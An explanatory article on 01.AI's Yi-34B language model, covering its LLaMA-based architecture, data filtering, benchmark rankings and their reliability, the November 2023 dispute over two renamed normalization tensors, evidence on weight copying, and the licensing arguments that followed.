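# Yi-34B: 01.AI's 2023 open model and the dispute over its LLaMA architecture

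## 01.AI, Yi-34B and its leaderboard rank

Yi-34B is a large language model for English and Chinese with 34 billion parameters, which the Beijing company 01.AI released in November 2023. 01.AI published it with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Within days it ranked first among pretrained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the hosting company Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. That month, developers noticed that Yi-34B had the same architecture as LLaMA, Meta's family of open-weight models, with two components renamed.

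Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who also runs the venture firm Sinovation Ventures, founded 01.AI in 2023. According to the South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*, Lee began assembling the team in March and started operations in June. By early November the company was valued at more than US$1 billion, after a funding round that included the cloud unit of Alibaba, which also owns the newspaper. VentureBeat reported that Sinovation and Alibaba Cloud led the initial funding but that the amount was unclear. Lee said in TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model* (2023) that the team wrote its first line of code in June and had a product four months later. Using a proven design helped 01.AI work that fast and let it spend its effort elsewhere.

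01.AI's project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, dates the first two models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, to 2 November. On 5 November, 01.AI released versions that can take in 200,000 tokens at once, or roughly 400,000 Chinese characters. An invitation-only test of the chat model began on 8 November. The chat models came out on 23 November, along with compressed copies for smaller machines.

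### The design

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its architecture specifies which operations it performs, in what order and at what sizes. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers those operations use, and they start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights to make the right tokens slightly more probable. A model file stores the finished weights in named arrays of numbers called tensors, and software uses the names to find each part of the model. Two models can therefore have exactly the same architecture but no trained weights in common. Most of the argument about Yi-34B concerns this distinction between architecture and weights.

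Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on example conversations, turns a base model into a chat model.

Four months after releasing Yi-34B, 01.AI published a technical report, *Yi* (2024), which acknowledges that the model's code builds on Meta's LLaMA implementation. The model is a decoder-only Transformer, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Each token passes through 60 layers as a list of 7,168 numbers (the hidden size). Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

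In the attention step, the model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one. The results determine how much each token's value contributes to a weighted average, which the querying token takes in. Every layer of Yi-34B does this in parallel with 56 query heads of 128 numbers each. In the original Transformer, each query head has its own key-value head. Yi-34B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share a key-value head. It has 8 key-value heads, each shared by seven query heads.

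The technique saves memory. While the model writes, the software has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. With 8 heads at 16 bits per number, this takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 1 GB for the 4,096-token window in which 01.AI trained the model. With 56 heads, it would take 7 GB. For a 200,000-token window, the figures are about 49 GB and 344 GB. Meta used the technique only in the largest Llama 2 model, while 01.AI used it in both of its own models.

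SwiGLU belongs to the feed-forward step. It multiplies the input by two different sets of weights, bends one of the results through a smooth curve called Swish, and multiplies the two together number by number, so that one acts as a gate on the other:

$$W_2\,(\mathrm{Swish}(W_1x)\odot W_3x)$$

That takes three weight matrices, where the older design has two. To keep the number of weights the same, the designers narrow the inside of the step from 4 times the hidden size to 8/3 times (3 × 8/3 = 2 × 4).

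Rotary position embeddings supply word order, which attention alone handles poorly. They rotate each token's query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result reflects the distance between the tokens and not their absolute positions. 01.AI changed the base frequency of these rotations to suit long texts, then briefly continued pretraining with more long documents in the data.

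Meta invented nothing in this list. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, points out that every difference between Llama 2 and the 2017 Transformer came from openly published work. 01.AI bases its own claim to originality on its data.

### The data

The pipeline starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software identifies each page's language and computes its perplexity, a measure of how badly a simple language model predicts the text. Rules then remove pages that come from blocklisted sites, are garbled, are the wrong length, contain too many odd symbols, or repeat themselves. 01.AI also anonymised email addresses and phone numbers.

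01.AI then filters the text with four trained scorers. One discards text with perplexity far above average, and another favours pages close to Wikipedia in quality. A third catches documents made of unrelated sentences. The last removes toxic material, which 01.AI defines to include violence, pornography and political propaganda. The company found simple rules inadequate for Chinese pages in particular, because the Chinese part of Common Crawl has a higher share of pornography and gambling.

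01.AI then clusters pages by meaning, labels the clusters for quality and drops the bad ones. To remove duplicates, it uses MinHash, which finds near-identical documents by comparing short fingerprints of them, and an exact-match pass that deletes repeated passages. A topic model sorts the remaining text, and 01.AI reduces the amount of text it considers less helpful, mostly advertisements.

After filtering, the training data came to 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. 01.AI writes that it prefers 3 trillion tokens processed this way to 10 trillion without extensive filtering. It also chose not to include much mathematics or code, reasoning that later training could add those skills.

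01.AI thinks its data cleaning made the model good, and it may well be right, but the evidence is thin. The *Yi* report compares Yi-34B and Alibaba's Qwen-14B with the much larger Falcon-180B and infers from the smaller models' better scores that their data was better, though it says only that Falcon's data was "presumably" of lower quality. Outsiders can't inspect Yi's data either. The OSAI Index, which grades how open AI models are, lists the base model's training data as undocumented in its *Yi* entry.

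For the chat model, 01.AI used fewer than 10,000 multi-turn dialogues, while some other projects had used millions of examples. Its machine-learning engineers checked every dialogue and revised the set over several rounds of user feedback. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 sequences, or about two passes through the set if each sequence held one dialogue. To find the right mix of skills, the team tried each skill's data at full proportion, a half, a quarter and so on down to one sixty-fourth. Answers generally followed a set format of an introduction, a body that was usually a bulleted list, and a conclusion.

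### Why 34 billion

01.AI chose 34 billion parameters so that the model could run on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, the model's weights take 68 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, called quantization, cuts that to 17 GB, and 01.AI's project page gives 20 GB as the practical minimum for the 4-bit chat model. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 GB at 4 bits, which does not fit on the card.

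Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. 01.AI puts the loss at under 1% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions across academic subjects, but its own table shows the 4-bit chat model scoring 1.1 points lower with five worked examples in the prompt and 1.8 points lower with none. The loss is still small given that the model needs one card instead of several.

A smaller model can compensate for its size by training on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) had shown this with Chinchilla, which scored 67.6 on MMLU, 7.6 points above the much larger Gopher. Any training budget has a best split between model size and amount of text, and 01.AI puts the compute-optimal amount for a model of Yi-34B's size at around 1 trillion tokens. It used 3.1 trillion, or about 91 per parameter. In principle, a larger model trained on less text would have made better use of the same training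 budget, but training is a one-time expense, and a smaller model costs users less every time they run it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Yi-34B took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, less than the 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

*The Fine Line* (2024), a study of how abilities develop during pretraining, reports that Yi-34B's MMLU score rose over the first trillion tokens, from 62.6 at the first checkpoint to 71.5 at the last. The finished model scored 76.3. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the remaining 2.1 trillion tokens added about five points.

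### What first place meant

Hugging Face ran the same tests on all the open models on its leaderboard and ranked them by average score. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) lists seven tests: MMLU, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and DROP (reading comprehension).

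On 6 November, TMTPost reported an average of 70.72 for Yi-34B, the highest of any pretrained model and ahead of both Llama 2 70B and Falcon-180B. Chen and colleagues give it 69.42, slightly below their 70.21 for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free ChatGPT at the time. The two Yi-34B averages probably cover different sets of tests. Hugging Face's archive of its runs on the model, *details_01-ai__Yi-34B*, contains two large result files from 2 November and a much smaller one from 8 November, after TMTPost's report. The smaller file would fit a late addition to the set of tests.

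Yi-34B ranked first only among base models with open weights, a narrower claim than some of the publicity suggested. The ranking excluded closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet 01.AI's project page lists Claude, whose weights have never been open, among the "open-source" models that Yi-34B outranked. The company also claimed first place among open models on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where Yi-34B scored 81.4 and GPT-4 scored 69.9. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained mostly on English, scored 50.1.

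01.AI emphasized Yi-34B's comparison with Llama 2 70B most, but the comparison differs between the company's November 2023 model card and its March 2024 *Yi* report. *Yi 34B 4.0bpw h6 exl2*, a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face, preserves the model card. The report covers mostly the same tests.

| Test | Yi-34B, card | Llama 2 70B, card | Yi-34B, report | Llama 2 70B, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
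| MMLU | 76.3 | 68.9 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 54.3 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 64.9 |
| Gaokao (Chinese university entrance exam) | 82.8 | 49.8 | 82.8 | 23.3 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 80.1 | 71.9 | 80.7 | 72.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.4 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Mathematics and code together | 37.1 | 36.8 | – | – |
| Mathematics | – | – | 40.8 | 35.2 |
| Code | – | – | 32.1 | 38.4 |

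On BIG-Bench Hard, Yi-34B went from 3 points ahead of Llama 2 to nearly 11 behind because Llama 2's score rose while Yi-34B's stayed the same. On Gaokao, Llama 2's score fell by more than half. The heading for Gaokao changed from zero-shot (no worked examples in the prompt) to five-shot, but Yi-34B's score is 82.8 under both.

01.AI openly explains the cause. It copied published scores where it found them and ran its own tests where it did not, and it warns that prompts, sampling and the processing of answers can change results considerably. The report also contains clear errors, such as a code score for Skywork, another Chinese model, that is more than three times what the report's own breakdown supports. The table therefore cannot settle which model was better at BIG-Bench Hard.

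The MMLU lead is firmer, at about 7 points in both versions. TMTPost also singled out MMLU as a test on which Yi-34B was well ahead in Hugging Face's rankings. The deficit in code looks real too, since Yi-34B trails on both programming tests included in the average, as one would expect from a model trained on little code. The deficit did not show in November because the card combined code with mathematics, where Yi-34B was stronger.

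### Outside checks

01.AI claimed that its chat model, Yi-34B-Chat, came close to GPT-3.5 in human preference. The two best-known tests of the time ranked the models in opposite order. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Yi-34B-Chat won 94.08% of comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 89.37%. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, Yi-34B-Chat was rated 1110 and GPT-3.5 was rated 1117.

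LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that ran the Arena, rates Yi-34B-Chat at 1102, against 1112 two weeks earlier. With a 10-point gap, the lower-rated model should win about 48.6% of the time. Yi-34B-Chat had only 3,123 votes, so chance alone could move its rating by about 10 points. The Arena results therefore support "close to GPT-3.5". They also place Yi-34B-Chat 33 points above Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model.

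The AlpacaEval result is less reliable. Chen and colleagues list Yi-34B at 29.66% on a later version of the test, above GPT-4 at 23.58%, although Arena voters clearly preferred GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the problem to the judge's bias toward long answers. Asking one model to be verbose instead of concise raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%.

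To correct this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. This raised the ranking's correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Their published comparison includes a variant of Yi-34B-Chat that uses a second model, PairRM, to choose among candidate answers. With their correction, the variant's score fell from 31.2% to 28.8% and it dropped eight places, while GPT-4 rose from 23.6% to 38.1% and GPT-3.5 from 9.2% to 19.3%. The variant's score had been more than three times GPT-3.5's and was now about one and a half times as high. Dubois and colleagues mention that such judges are also prone to a bias involving lists, which their correction does not address,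 and 01.AI had trained its chat model to answer in bulleted lists.

A model can also score well from memory if a benchmark's questions and answers get into its training data. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) measured this effect by deliberately training a 3-billion-parameter model on the tests, which raised its MMLU score from 26 to 87. This extreme case is not evidence about Yi-34B, but it shows that a high score proves little when the training data is secret.

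In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested the Yi family. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and matched them for difficulty, so that a model which had learned the skill should do equally well on both sets. The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, and Yi showed the same pattern "to a lesser extent". Even the most overfitted models could still solve many of the new problems. This suggests that Yi's mathematics scores were somewhat inflated, but the study did not test MMLU, where Yi-34B's lead mattered most.

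01.AI itself tested its chat models on a 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics. It reports that Yi-34B-Chat did well on both the exam and GSM8K, and that the 6-billion-parameter version did well on neither.

Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones in 2024, and Yi-34B's old results are now archived. The new leaderboard includes 01.AI's later Yi-1.5-34B, but averages from the two leaderboards are not comparable, so the new results cannot confirm or overturn Yi-34B's November 2023 ranking.

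The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. According to its *Yi-34B* page, the model ranked 5th of 33 tracked models on this index when it came out and now ranks 206th of 253. The page is not wholly independent of 01.AI, since two of the scores it lists, 72% on BIG-Bench Hard and 76% on GSM8K, match the company's own figures for the chat model, not the base model.

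## The renamed tensors: concealment or oversight

In early November 2023 the developer Eric Hartford, who posts on Hugging Face as ehartford, thanked 01.AI for an "excellent model" and asked the company to rename two of its tensors. Hartford wrote that Yi-34B had exactly Llama's architecture except for those two names. Developers had built many tools around the Llama architecture, and those tools would work with Yi if the names matched. Hartford expected others to republish the model with Llama's names anyway, and suggested that 01.AI make the change itself before many people adopted the model.

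The developer chargoddard published a copy of the model, *Yi-34B-Llama*, with the same weights under the standard tensor names. It was easier to use. The original defined the model in its own Python file, so users had to let Hugging Face's software run code downloaded with the weights. The copy needed that permission only for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

On Tuesday 14 November Richard Lin, open source director of the Yi team, replied to Hartford and apologised. Lin wrote that the team had renamed several things in the code during training experiments and failed to change them back before release. Lin promised to restore the Llama names and review the rest of the code, and said Hartford could submit the fix or leave it to 01.AI. The next day 01.AI uploaded new model files with the note "compatible with Llama".

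The corrected model's settings list its architecture as "LlamaForCausalLM", the label Hugging Face's software uses for Llama models. In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, JosephusCheung asked what this implied. The reply was that 01.AI had "explicitly used the Llama architecture" but that Yi was not a derivative of Llama.

### What the renaming changed

Both renamed tensors belong to normalization, a small operation that keeps the numbers inside the model at a steady scale. Before each attention step and each feed-forward step, the model divides a token's 7,168 numbers by their root mean square, then multiplies each one by a learned factor:

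$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{7168}\sum_{j=1}^{7168} x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The renamed tensors hold the factors $g_i$. Each of the 60 layers has two such tensors, 120 in all. Together they contain 860,160 numbers, about one in 40,000 of the model's parameters.

| Tensor in the first layer | Llama name | Name in the original Yi-34B |
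|---|---|---|
| Normalization before attention | `input_layernorm` | `ln1` |
| Normalization before the feed-forward step | `post_attention_layernorm` | `ln2` |
| Query matrix | `q_proj` | `q_proj` |

Suppose a program written for Llama models tries to load the original Yi-34B. For layer 0, it looks for `model.layers.0.input_layernorm.weight`, but the file stores those 7,168 numbers under `model.layers.0.ln1.weight`, so the program stops with an error. A less strict program might use default values and continue, which is worse because the model then runs with the wrong numbers.

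The fix takes a few lines of code. According to a commenter in ehartford's thread, exllama, a program for running compressed models, looked for "ln1" and "ln2" in place of the usual names if a model's settings identified it as "YiForCausalLM". The alternative is to rename the tensors in the file, as chargoddard and then 01.AI did. Neither method changes the weights or the order of calculations, so the model gives the same output, and the names affect neither Yi-34B's quality nor its originality.

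### The charge

The case against 01.AI is about disclosure and doesn't depend on stolen weights. When the company launched Yi-34B, it said that the model had beaten Llama 2 70B and that it had trained the model from scratch, but not that it had started from Llama's code. Even after the chat models came out on 23 November, more than a week after Lin's apology, 01.AI's GitHub introduction to the models mentioned LLaMA only as a competitor in benchmark tables and as the source of a testing method.

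Yi-34B had its own label, its own code file and two renamed tensors, so it looked like a separate design. If it had loaded in Llama software without any changes, anyone who tried it could have seen that it used Llama's architecture. A customer or investor who read the launch publicity could have concluded that 01.AI had designed the architecture itself.

Some of the criticism came from the Chinese industry. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* quotes an AI entrepreneur in Hangzhou, who asked for anonymity. The entrepreneur wanted developers "to better honour" the conventions of open source, and compared this to citing a research paper. A commenter on Hugging Face reported widespread criticism in the Chinese media that week, and said many people believed 01.AI had changed the names to escape Llama 2's licence.

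The complaint about credit is fair, since citing the model whose code you started from takes only a sentence. 01.AI later added a line headed "Credits to Llama" to its project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, with a note on how the two models are related. The complaint about concealment needs more evidence, because a company can fail to give credit without trying to hide anything.

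### The defence

EleutherAI published the fullest defence in 2024, in reply to a New York Times article of 21 February that described Yi-34B as built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI called that description a misreading of Hartford's thread. It agreed that 01.AI had adopted Llama 2's architecture, but argued that this gave the company no innovation it couldn't already get from published research.

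EleutherAI traced each component to its source:

- Noam Shazeer of Google Brain introduced SwiGLU, the gated feed-forward step, in 2020. Google then used it in its PaLM models.
- Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced rotary position embeddings in 2021. EleutherAI itself helped to popularise them in the West.
- Several groups proposed placing normalization before each step, among them Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. The authors of the 2017 Transformer had already used this order but reported it inconsistently.
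- Shazeer proposed sharing one key-value head among all query heads in 2019. Google Research extended this to grouped-query attention in 2023.

Even the normalization step at the centre of the dispute did not originate with Meta. Chinese researchers had also contributed to the design that 01.AI, a Chinese company, was accused of taking.

The second part of the defence is that Meta disclosed almost nothing specific about the training data in its Llama 2 report and did not release the software it used to train the models. EleutherAI argues that the competitive advantage lies in the data and software, because everyone's architecture is so similar. 01.AI had to collect and clean its own data, build its own training system and pay for the training run. By this argument, Yi-34B is no more "built on" Llama 2 than on PaLM, which Google never released.

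EleutherAI calls mismatched tensor names common. Many of its own early models had the same problem, and it now checks compatibility before every release. Hartford took a similar view of the affair, telling the South China Morning Post that open-source developers "often share each other's code" and that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

I mostly accept this defence on the origin of the ideas, but it is weaker on the names. EleutherAI describes two developers who happened to choose different conventions, whereas Lin says 01.AI had Llama's names, changed them and forgot to change them back. The defence also barely addresses credit, which researchers give by citing papers even when anyone is free to use the ideas.

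### What 01.AI took from LLaMA

01.AI started from existing code, not only from an idea. *Yi* states that the model's code "is based on LLaMA's implementation", although anyone could have written equivalent code from the published papers, as EleutherAI's argument implies.

The borrowed part was probably the model definition, the file that specifies which operations the model performs. Training at this scale also requires much other software. *Yi* describes 01.AI's own systems for spreading jobs across several cloud providers and recovering automatically from failures, and Meta had published nothing comparable that 01.AI could have copied.

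The names also indicate that 01.AI probably worked from Hugging Face's rewrite of LLaMA for its Transformers library, which matters for the licence. Each layer has nine weight tensors, and the seven that 01.AI did not rename had Hugging Face's names. The names that Hartford asked for on the other two, the normalization tensors, also come from the rewrite. Meta's original code calls them `attention_norm` and `ffn_norm`.

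Starting from working code reduced 01.AI's risk as well as saving it time. An error in a model definition can waste weeks of training, and LLaMA's design had already worked in several large training runs. On its project page, 01.AI praises the design's stability and "reliable convergence", and thanks the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch. If 01.AI's account is right, "trained from scratch" fairly described the weights, but it left out where the code came from.

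### Whether 01.AI copied weights

Copying weights would have been far more serious, because it would have given 01.AI the results of training that Meta had paid for. The models' sizes rule out simple copying for Yi-34B. The table compares both Yi models with the LLaMA models Meta had released by November 2023, including Code Llama, its version for programming. The smaller Code Llama models have the same layer sizes as Llama 2 7B and 13B.

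| Model | Hidden size | Layers | Query heads | Key-value heads | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 64,000 |
| LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA 33B | 6,656 | 60 | 52 | 52 | 32,000 |
| **Yi-34B** | 7,168 | 60 | 56 | 8 | 64,000 |
| Code Llama 34B | 8,192 | 48 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |
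| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 64 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |

Yi-34B has a hidden size of 7,168, which no released LLaMA model shares, and the hidden size sets the dimensions of nearly every matrix. A query matrix is 7,168 by 7,168 in Yi-34B and 6,656 by 6,656 in LLaMA 33B, so one can't be loaded into the other. 01.AI could have enlarged LLaMA 33B, which also has 60 layers, by adding rows and columns and then training it further, but no one has produced evidence that it did.

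Yi-6B is the harder case because it matches the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models in hidden size, layers and query heads. To build it from LLaMA's weights, 01.AI would have needed new tables for converting tokens into numbers and back, since the vocabulary differs, and would have had to reduce 32 key-value heads to 4. Google's paper on grouped-query attention describes how to make that reduction in a trained model by averaging heads together. Someone would therefore have to examine Yi-6B's weights to tell whether they came from LLaMA.

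*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared the weights of Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B as part of a test of methods for tracing a model's ancestry. One method, AWM, pairs up the layers of two models and measures how similar their attention weights are. Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B scored 0.0067, the same as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A second method, HuReF, also compares attention weights and gave the Yi pair 0.066. Models that shared a pretrained base scored at least 0.996 on both methods.

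A third method, which compares only how widely the weights spread in each layer, gave Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B a score of 0.89. A high score here is not a sign of copying, because the method gave 0.95 to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's model, a pair that the study also classes as unrelated.

This evidence doesn't show whether a trace of LLaMA would survive 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, because the pairs with a shared base differed only by fine-tuning and similar later training, which changes weights much less than that much pretraining could. A different fingerprinting method suggests that a trace might survive. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, summarise how the strength of one set of feed-forward weights is distributed at eight depths in a model. They measured a similarity of 0.97 between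 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain the model on more than 5 trillion tokens. None of their unrelated pairs scored above 0.23. Their test of a Yi model provides little evidence about 2023, because it compares the later Yi-1.5-9B with a Llama model released after it.

None of these results covers Yi-34B, the model on which copying would have saved the most money. The smaller model is still useful evidence, since 01.AI released the two together and describes the same training process for both. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives a way to calculate how probable the similarity between two models would be if they had started from separate random weights. Across 210 pairs of open-weight models, the test identified every pair that was not independent. A second version works on models with different architectures and on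 weights that someone has tried to disguise. The weights of Yi-34B and LLaMA are public, so researchers could run the test without 01.AI's help. On present evidence, 01.AI very probably trained its own weights.

### Whether the renaming was deliberate

01.AI gave three explanations in two days:

| Audience | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 14 November | The team renamed parts of the code for "experimental requirements" and forgot to change them back |
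| Chinese media | 14 November | Yi used the proven structure of GPT and drew on leading public results |
| South China Morning Post | 15 November | The team changed the names to "fully test" the model and had no intention of masking its source |

The second account comes from TechNode's summary of what 01.AI had told Chinese outlets. It is true, since GPT and LLaMA are both decoder-only Transformers, but it refers to GPT when the question was about LLaMA. The other two are compatible, since in both someone changed the names on purpose for testing and the "oversight" was leaving them in the release. Neither identifies the experiment that needed new names.

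01.AI may have had an innocent reason for renaming the tensors. *Yi* mentions extensive early experiments with the architecture. A team that was moving the normalization step around would find "post_attention_layernorm" misleading and might well prefer a neutral name like "ln2". The new names were also ordinary. OpenAI's GPT-2 code calls the same two components `ln_1` and `ln_2`. This explanation is a guess, and 01.AI has not confirmed it.

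Someone who wanted to hide LLaMA's influence from engineers would have changed much more than 01.AI did. The renaming left seven of the nine names in each layer untouched, and both the file containing them and the accompanying code were public. Developers noticed the renaming within days. It also made the model harder to use just when 01.AI wanted people to adopt it.

A weak disguise might still have been enough for investors and journalists, who don't read tensor names. 01.AI also published a separate code file under Yi's name, which it would not have needed if it had released the model in Llama format. Other developers do the same for innocent reasons, but the extra file shows that forgetting to restore two names cannot fully explain how the release looked. The missing credit is stronger evidence against the company, because no training experiment required it to leave LLaMA out of its announcements.

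Oversight is the more likely explanation for the two names, but 01.AI could settle the matter with its internal records. If checkpoints saved early in the training run contain "ln1" and "ln2", the renaming came long before the launch, as Lin's account implies. If the early checkpoints have Llama's names and the new ones first appear in the script that prepared the files for release, his account is wrong. Messages from the days before the launch could also show whether anyone had asked about crediting LLaMA and what the company decided.

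## The licence dispute and the later Yi models

Restoring the LLaMA names fixed the compatibility problem but started an argument about licences. In ehartford's thread, JosephusCheung objected that a Yi model in LLaMA's exact format would come under Meta's Llama 2 licence, even if 01.AI had trained the weights itself. Hartford and others disagreed. The licence text supports one important point in JosephusCheung's argument, but not its conclusion.

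### The claim against Yi

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* defines "Llama 2" as the models, software and algorithms that Meta distributes on its download page. This includes model code and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the models, as well as trained weights. "Llama Materials" means Llama 2 and its documentation, or any portion of them. Anyone who uses or distributes any part of the materials accepts the agreement, even without clicking a button.

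JosephusCheung used these definitions to argue that running a model in LLaMA's format requires LLaMA's model code, which is part of the Llama Materials. The licence forbids using the materials "to improve any other large language model", with an exception for Llama 2 and its derivative works. By this argument, 01.AI had to accept Meta's terms for Yi if it was a derivative of Llama 2, and was breaking the licence if it was not.

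Derivative status would have restricted 01.AI less than JosephusCheung thought. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Meta counted users only once, in the month before Llama 2's release, which Fortune (2023) identified as June, but JosephusCheung treated the rule as a continuing limit. 01.AI started operating that month. Affiliates' users also counted, so the rule could have applied to 01.AI through a large enough affiliate, but an investment from Alibaba would not automatically have made the two companies affiliates. The rule would have mattered more to very large internet companies that wanted to use Yi, since 01.AI would have had to give them Meta's licence agreement along with the model.

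JosephusCheung also thought that 01.AI would have to share ownership of Yi with Meta and with anyone who modified the model. Meta's licence doesn't support this. Under it, the licensee, not Meta, owns the derivative works the licensee makes, so 01.AI would have owned its changes. The clause doesn't cover ownership between 01.AI and its users.

The most serious risk for 01.AI was the licence's ban on improving other models. If 01.AI had broken it, Meta could have ended the licence and required 01.AI to delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. It is unclear whether this would have applied to Yi's weights, because the licence defines the Llama Materials as only what Meta distributes. The ban also fits JosephusCheung's example poorly, because running a finished model doesn't improve it, though training one with Meta's code might.

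Another clause requires licensees to include a copyright notice naming Meta in every copy of the materials they distribute. If Yi's code file had contained Meta's code, 01.AI would have had to give Meta the credit it omitted at launch.

### The replies

Hartford answered that the licence applies to trained weights and not to the architecture, which Meta had openly published. Hartford added that many applications accept the same commands as OpenAI's interface without coming under OpenAI's terms. Hartford was wrong to limit the licence to weights, since Meta's definition names several kinds of code, but the point about architecture is sound. US copyright protects a program's code but not the method it carries out, so a company can write its own program for the same design. Meta's definition does mention "algorithms", but a developer who never uses Meta's materials has not accepted the agreement.

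On its project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI says the Yi models are not derivatives because they "do not use Llama's weights". The weight comparisons support that claim, but it doesn't address an argument about code, and Meta's licence doesn't define "derivative works". 01.AI did at least apply the same test to others in its own *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023), which defines a "model" as learned weights and parameters. Under that agreement, a derivative is a modified Yi model, a work based on one, or a model made by transferring Yi's weights, activations or output patterns, so a model that borrowed only Yi's architecture would not count.

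The most useful reply came from a member of the Hugging Face team, who wrote that the LLaMA code in the Transformers library is not subject to Meta's licence, and that Hugging Face had made sure of this when it added the model. Renaming two tensors to suit that code could not change Yi's licence. Users can therefore run 01.AI's weights with Hugging Face's code without Meta's permission.

Hugging Face could only answer for its own library, so its answer does not settle which code 01.AI trained with. *Yi* refers to "LLaMA's implementation" without specifying whose version. EleutherAI notes that Meta had published its own file defining the architecture. If 01.AI started from that file, Meta's licence could still matter. The tensor names suggest Hugging Face's version, but they are not conclusive, because developers often train with one program and convert the weights to Hugging Face's format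 for release.

01.AI wrote its first code in June 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 in July, so the earliest code cannot have come from Llama 2. It could have come from the first LLaMA, which Meta had released in February under different terms, or from Hugging Face. Llama 2's licence would apply only if 01.AI had taken Meta's code after July, and no one has shown that it did.

The explanation most favourable to 01.AI is that Yi's original code file was an edited copy of Hugging Face's. Even then, 01.AI would have had to keep the existing copyright notices and mark its changes when it distributed the file, because Hugging Face publishes its library under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that requires both. Nobody in the thread raised this requirement.

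Meta does not appear to have objected publicly, and no one spoke for it in the thread. Its silence is only weak evidence that it had no case. EleutherAI points out that Meta benefits when Llama becomes the standard for open-weight software, so it had a commercial reason to leave Yi alone.

### 01.AI's own licence

Early press reports disagreed about Yi's licence terms. The Decoder reported that developers could use the models under Apache 2.0 but had to apply for free commercial use, which it found puzzling because Apache 2.0 already permits commercial use. McKay, in *Chinese AI Startup 01.AI Reaches Unicorn Status with Open-Source Model Yi-34B*, reported that a "Model License Agreement 2.0" allowed free academic use and required an application for commercial use. Most likely, Apache 2.0 covered 01.AI's code while the company's own agreement covered the weights, so anyone using the model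 had to follow the agreement's stricter terms.

01.AI first uploaded a LICENSE file for Yi-34B on 1 November 2023 and revised it the next day. It then changed the terms for the weights as follows:

| Date | Licence for the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2023 | Yi licence 2.0 | Needed 01.AI's written authorisation |
| 23 November 2023 | Yi licence 2.1 | Allowed once the user sent in a registration form |
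| Between 13 May and 29 July 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed without registration |

*Yi-34B-200K / LICENSE*, the licence file for the long-text model, went through the same last two steps, with no version between them. 01.AI made the final change between 13 May and 29 July, judging by the news list on its project page. When it replaced the licence, the newest item on the list was the release of Yi-1.5 on 13 May, and the 29 July item was not yet there.

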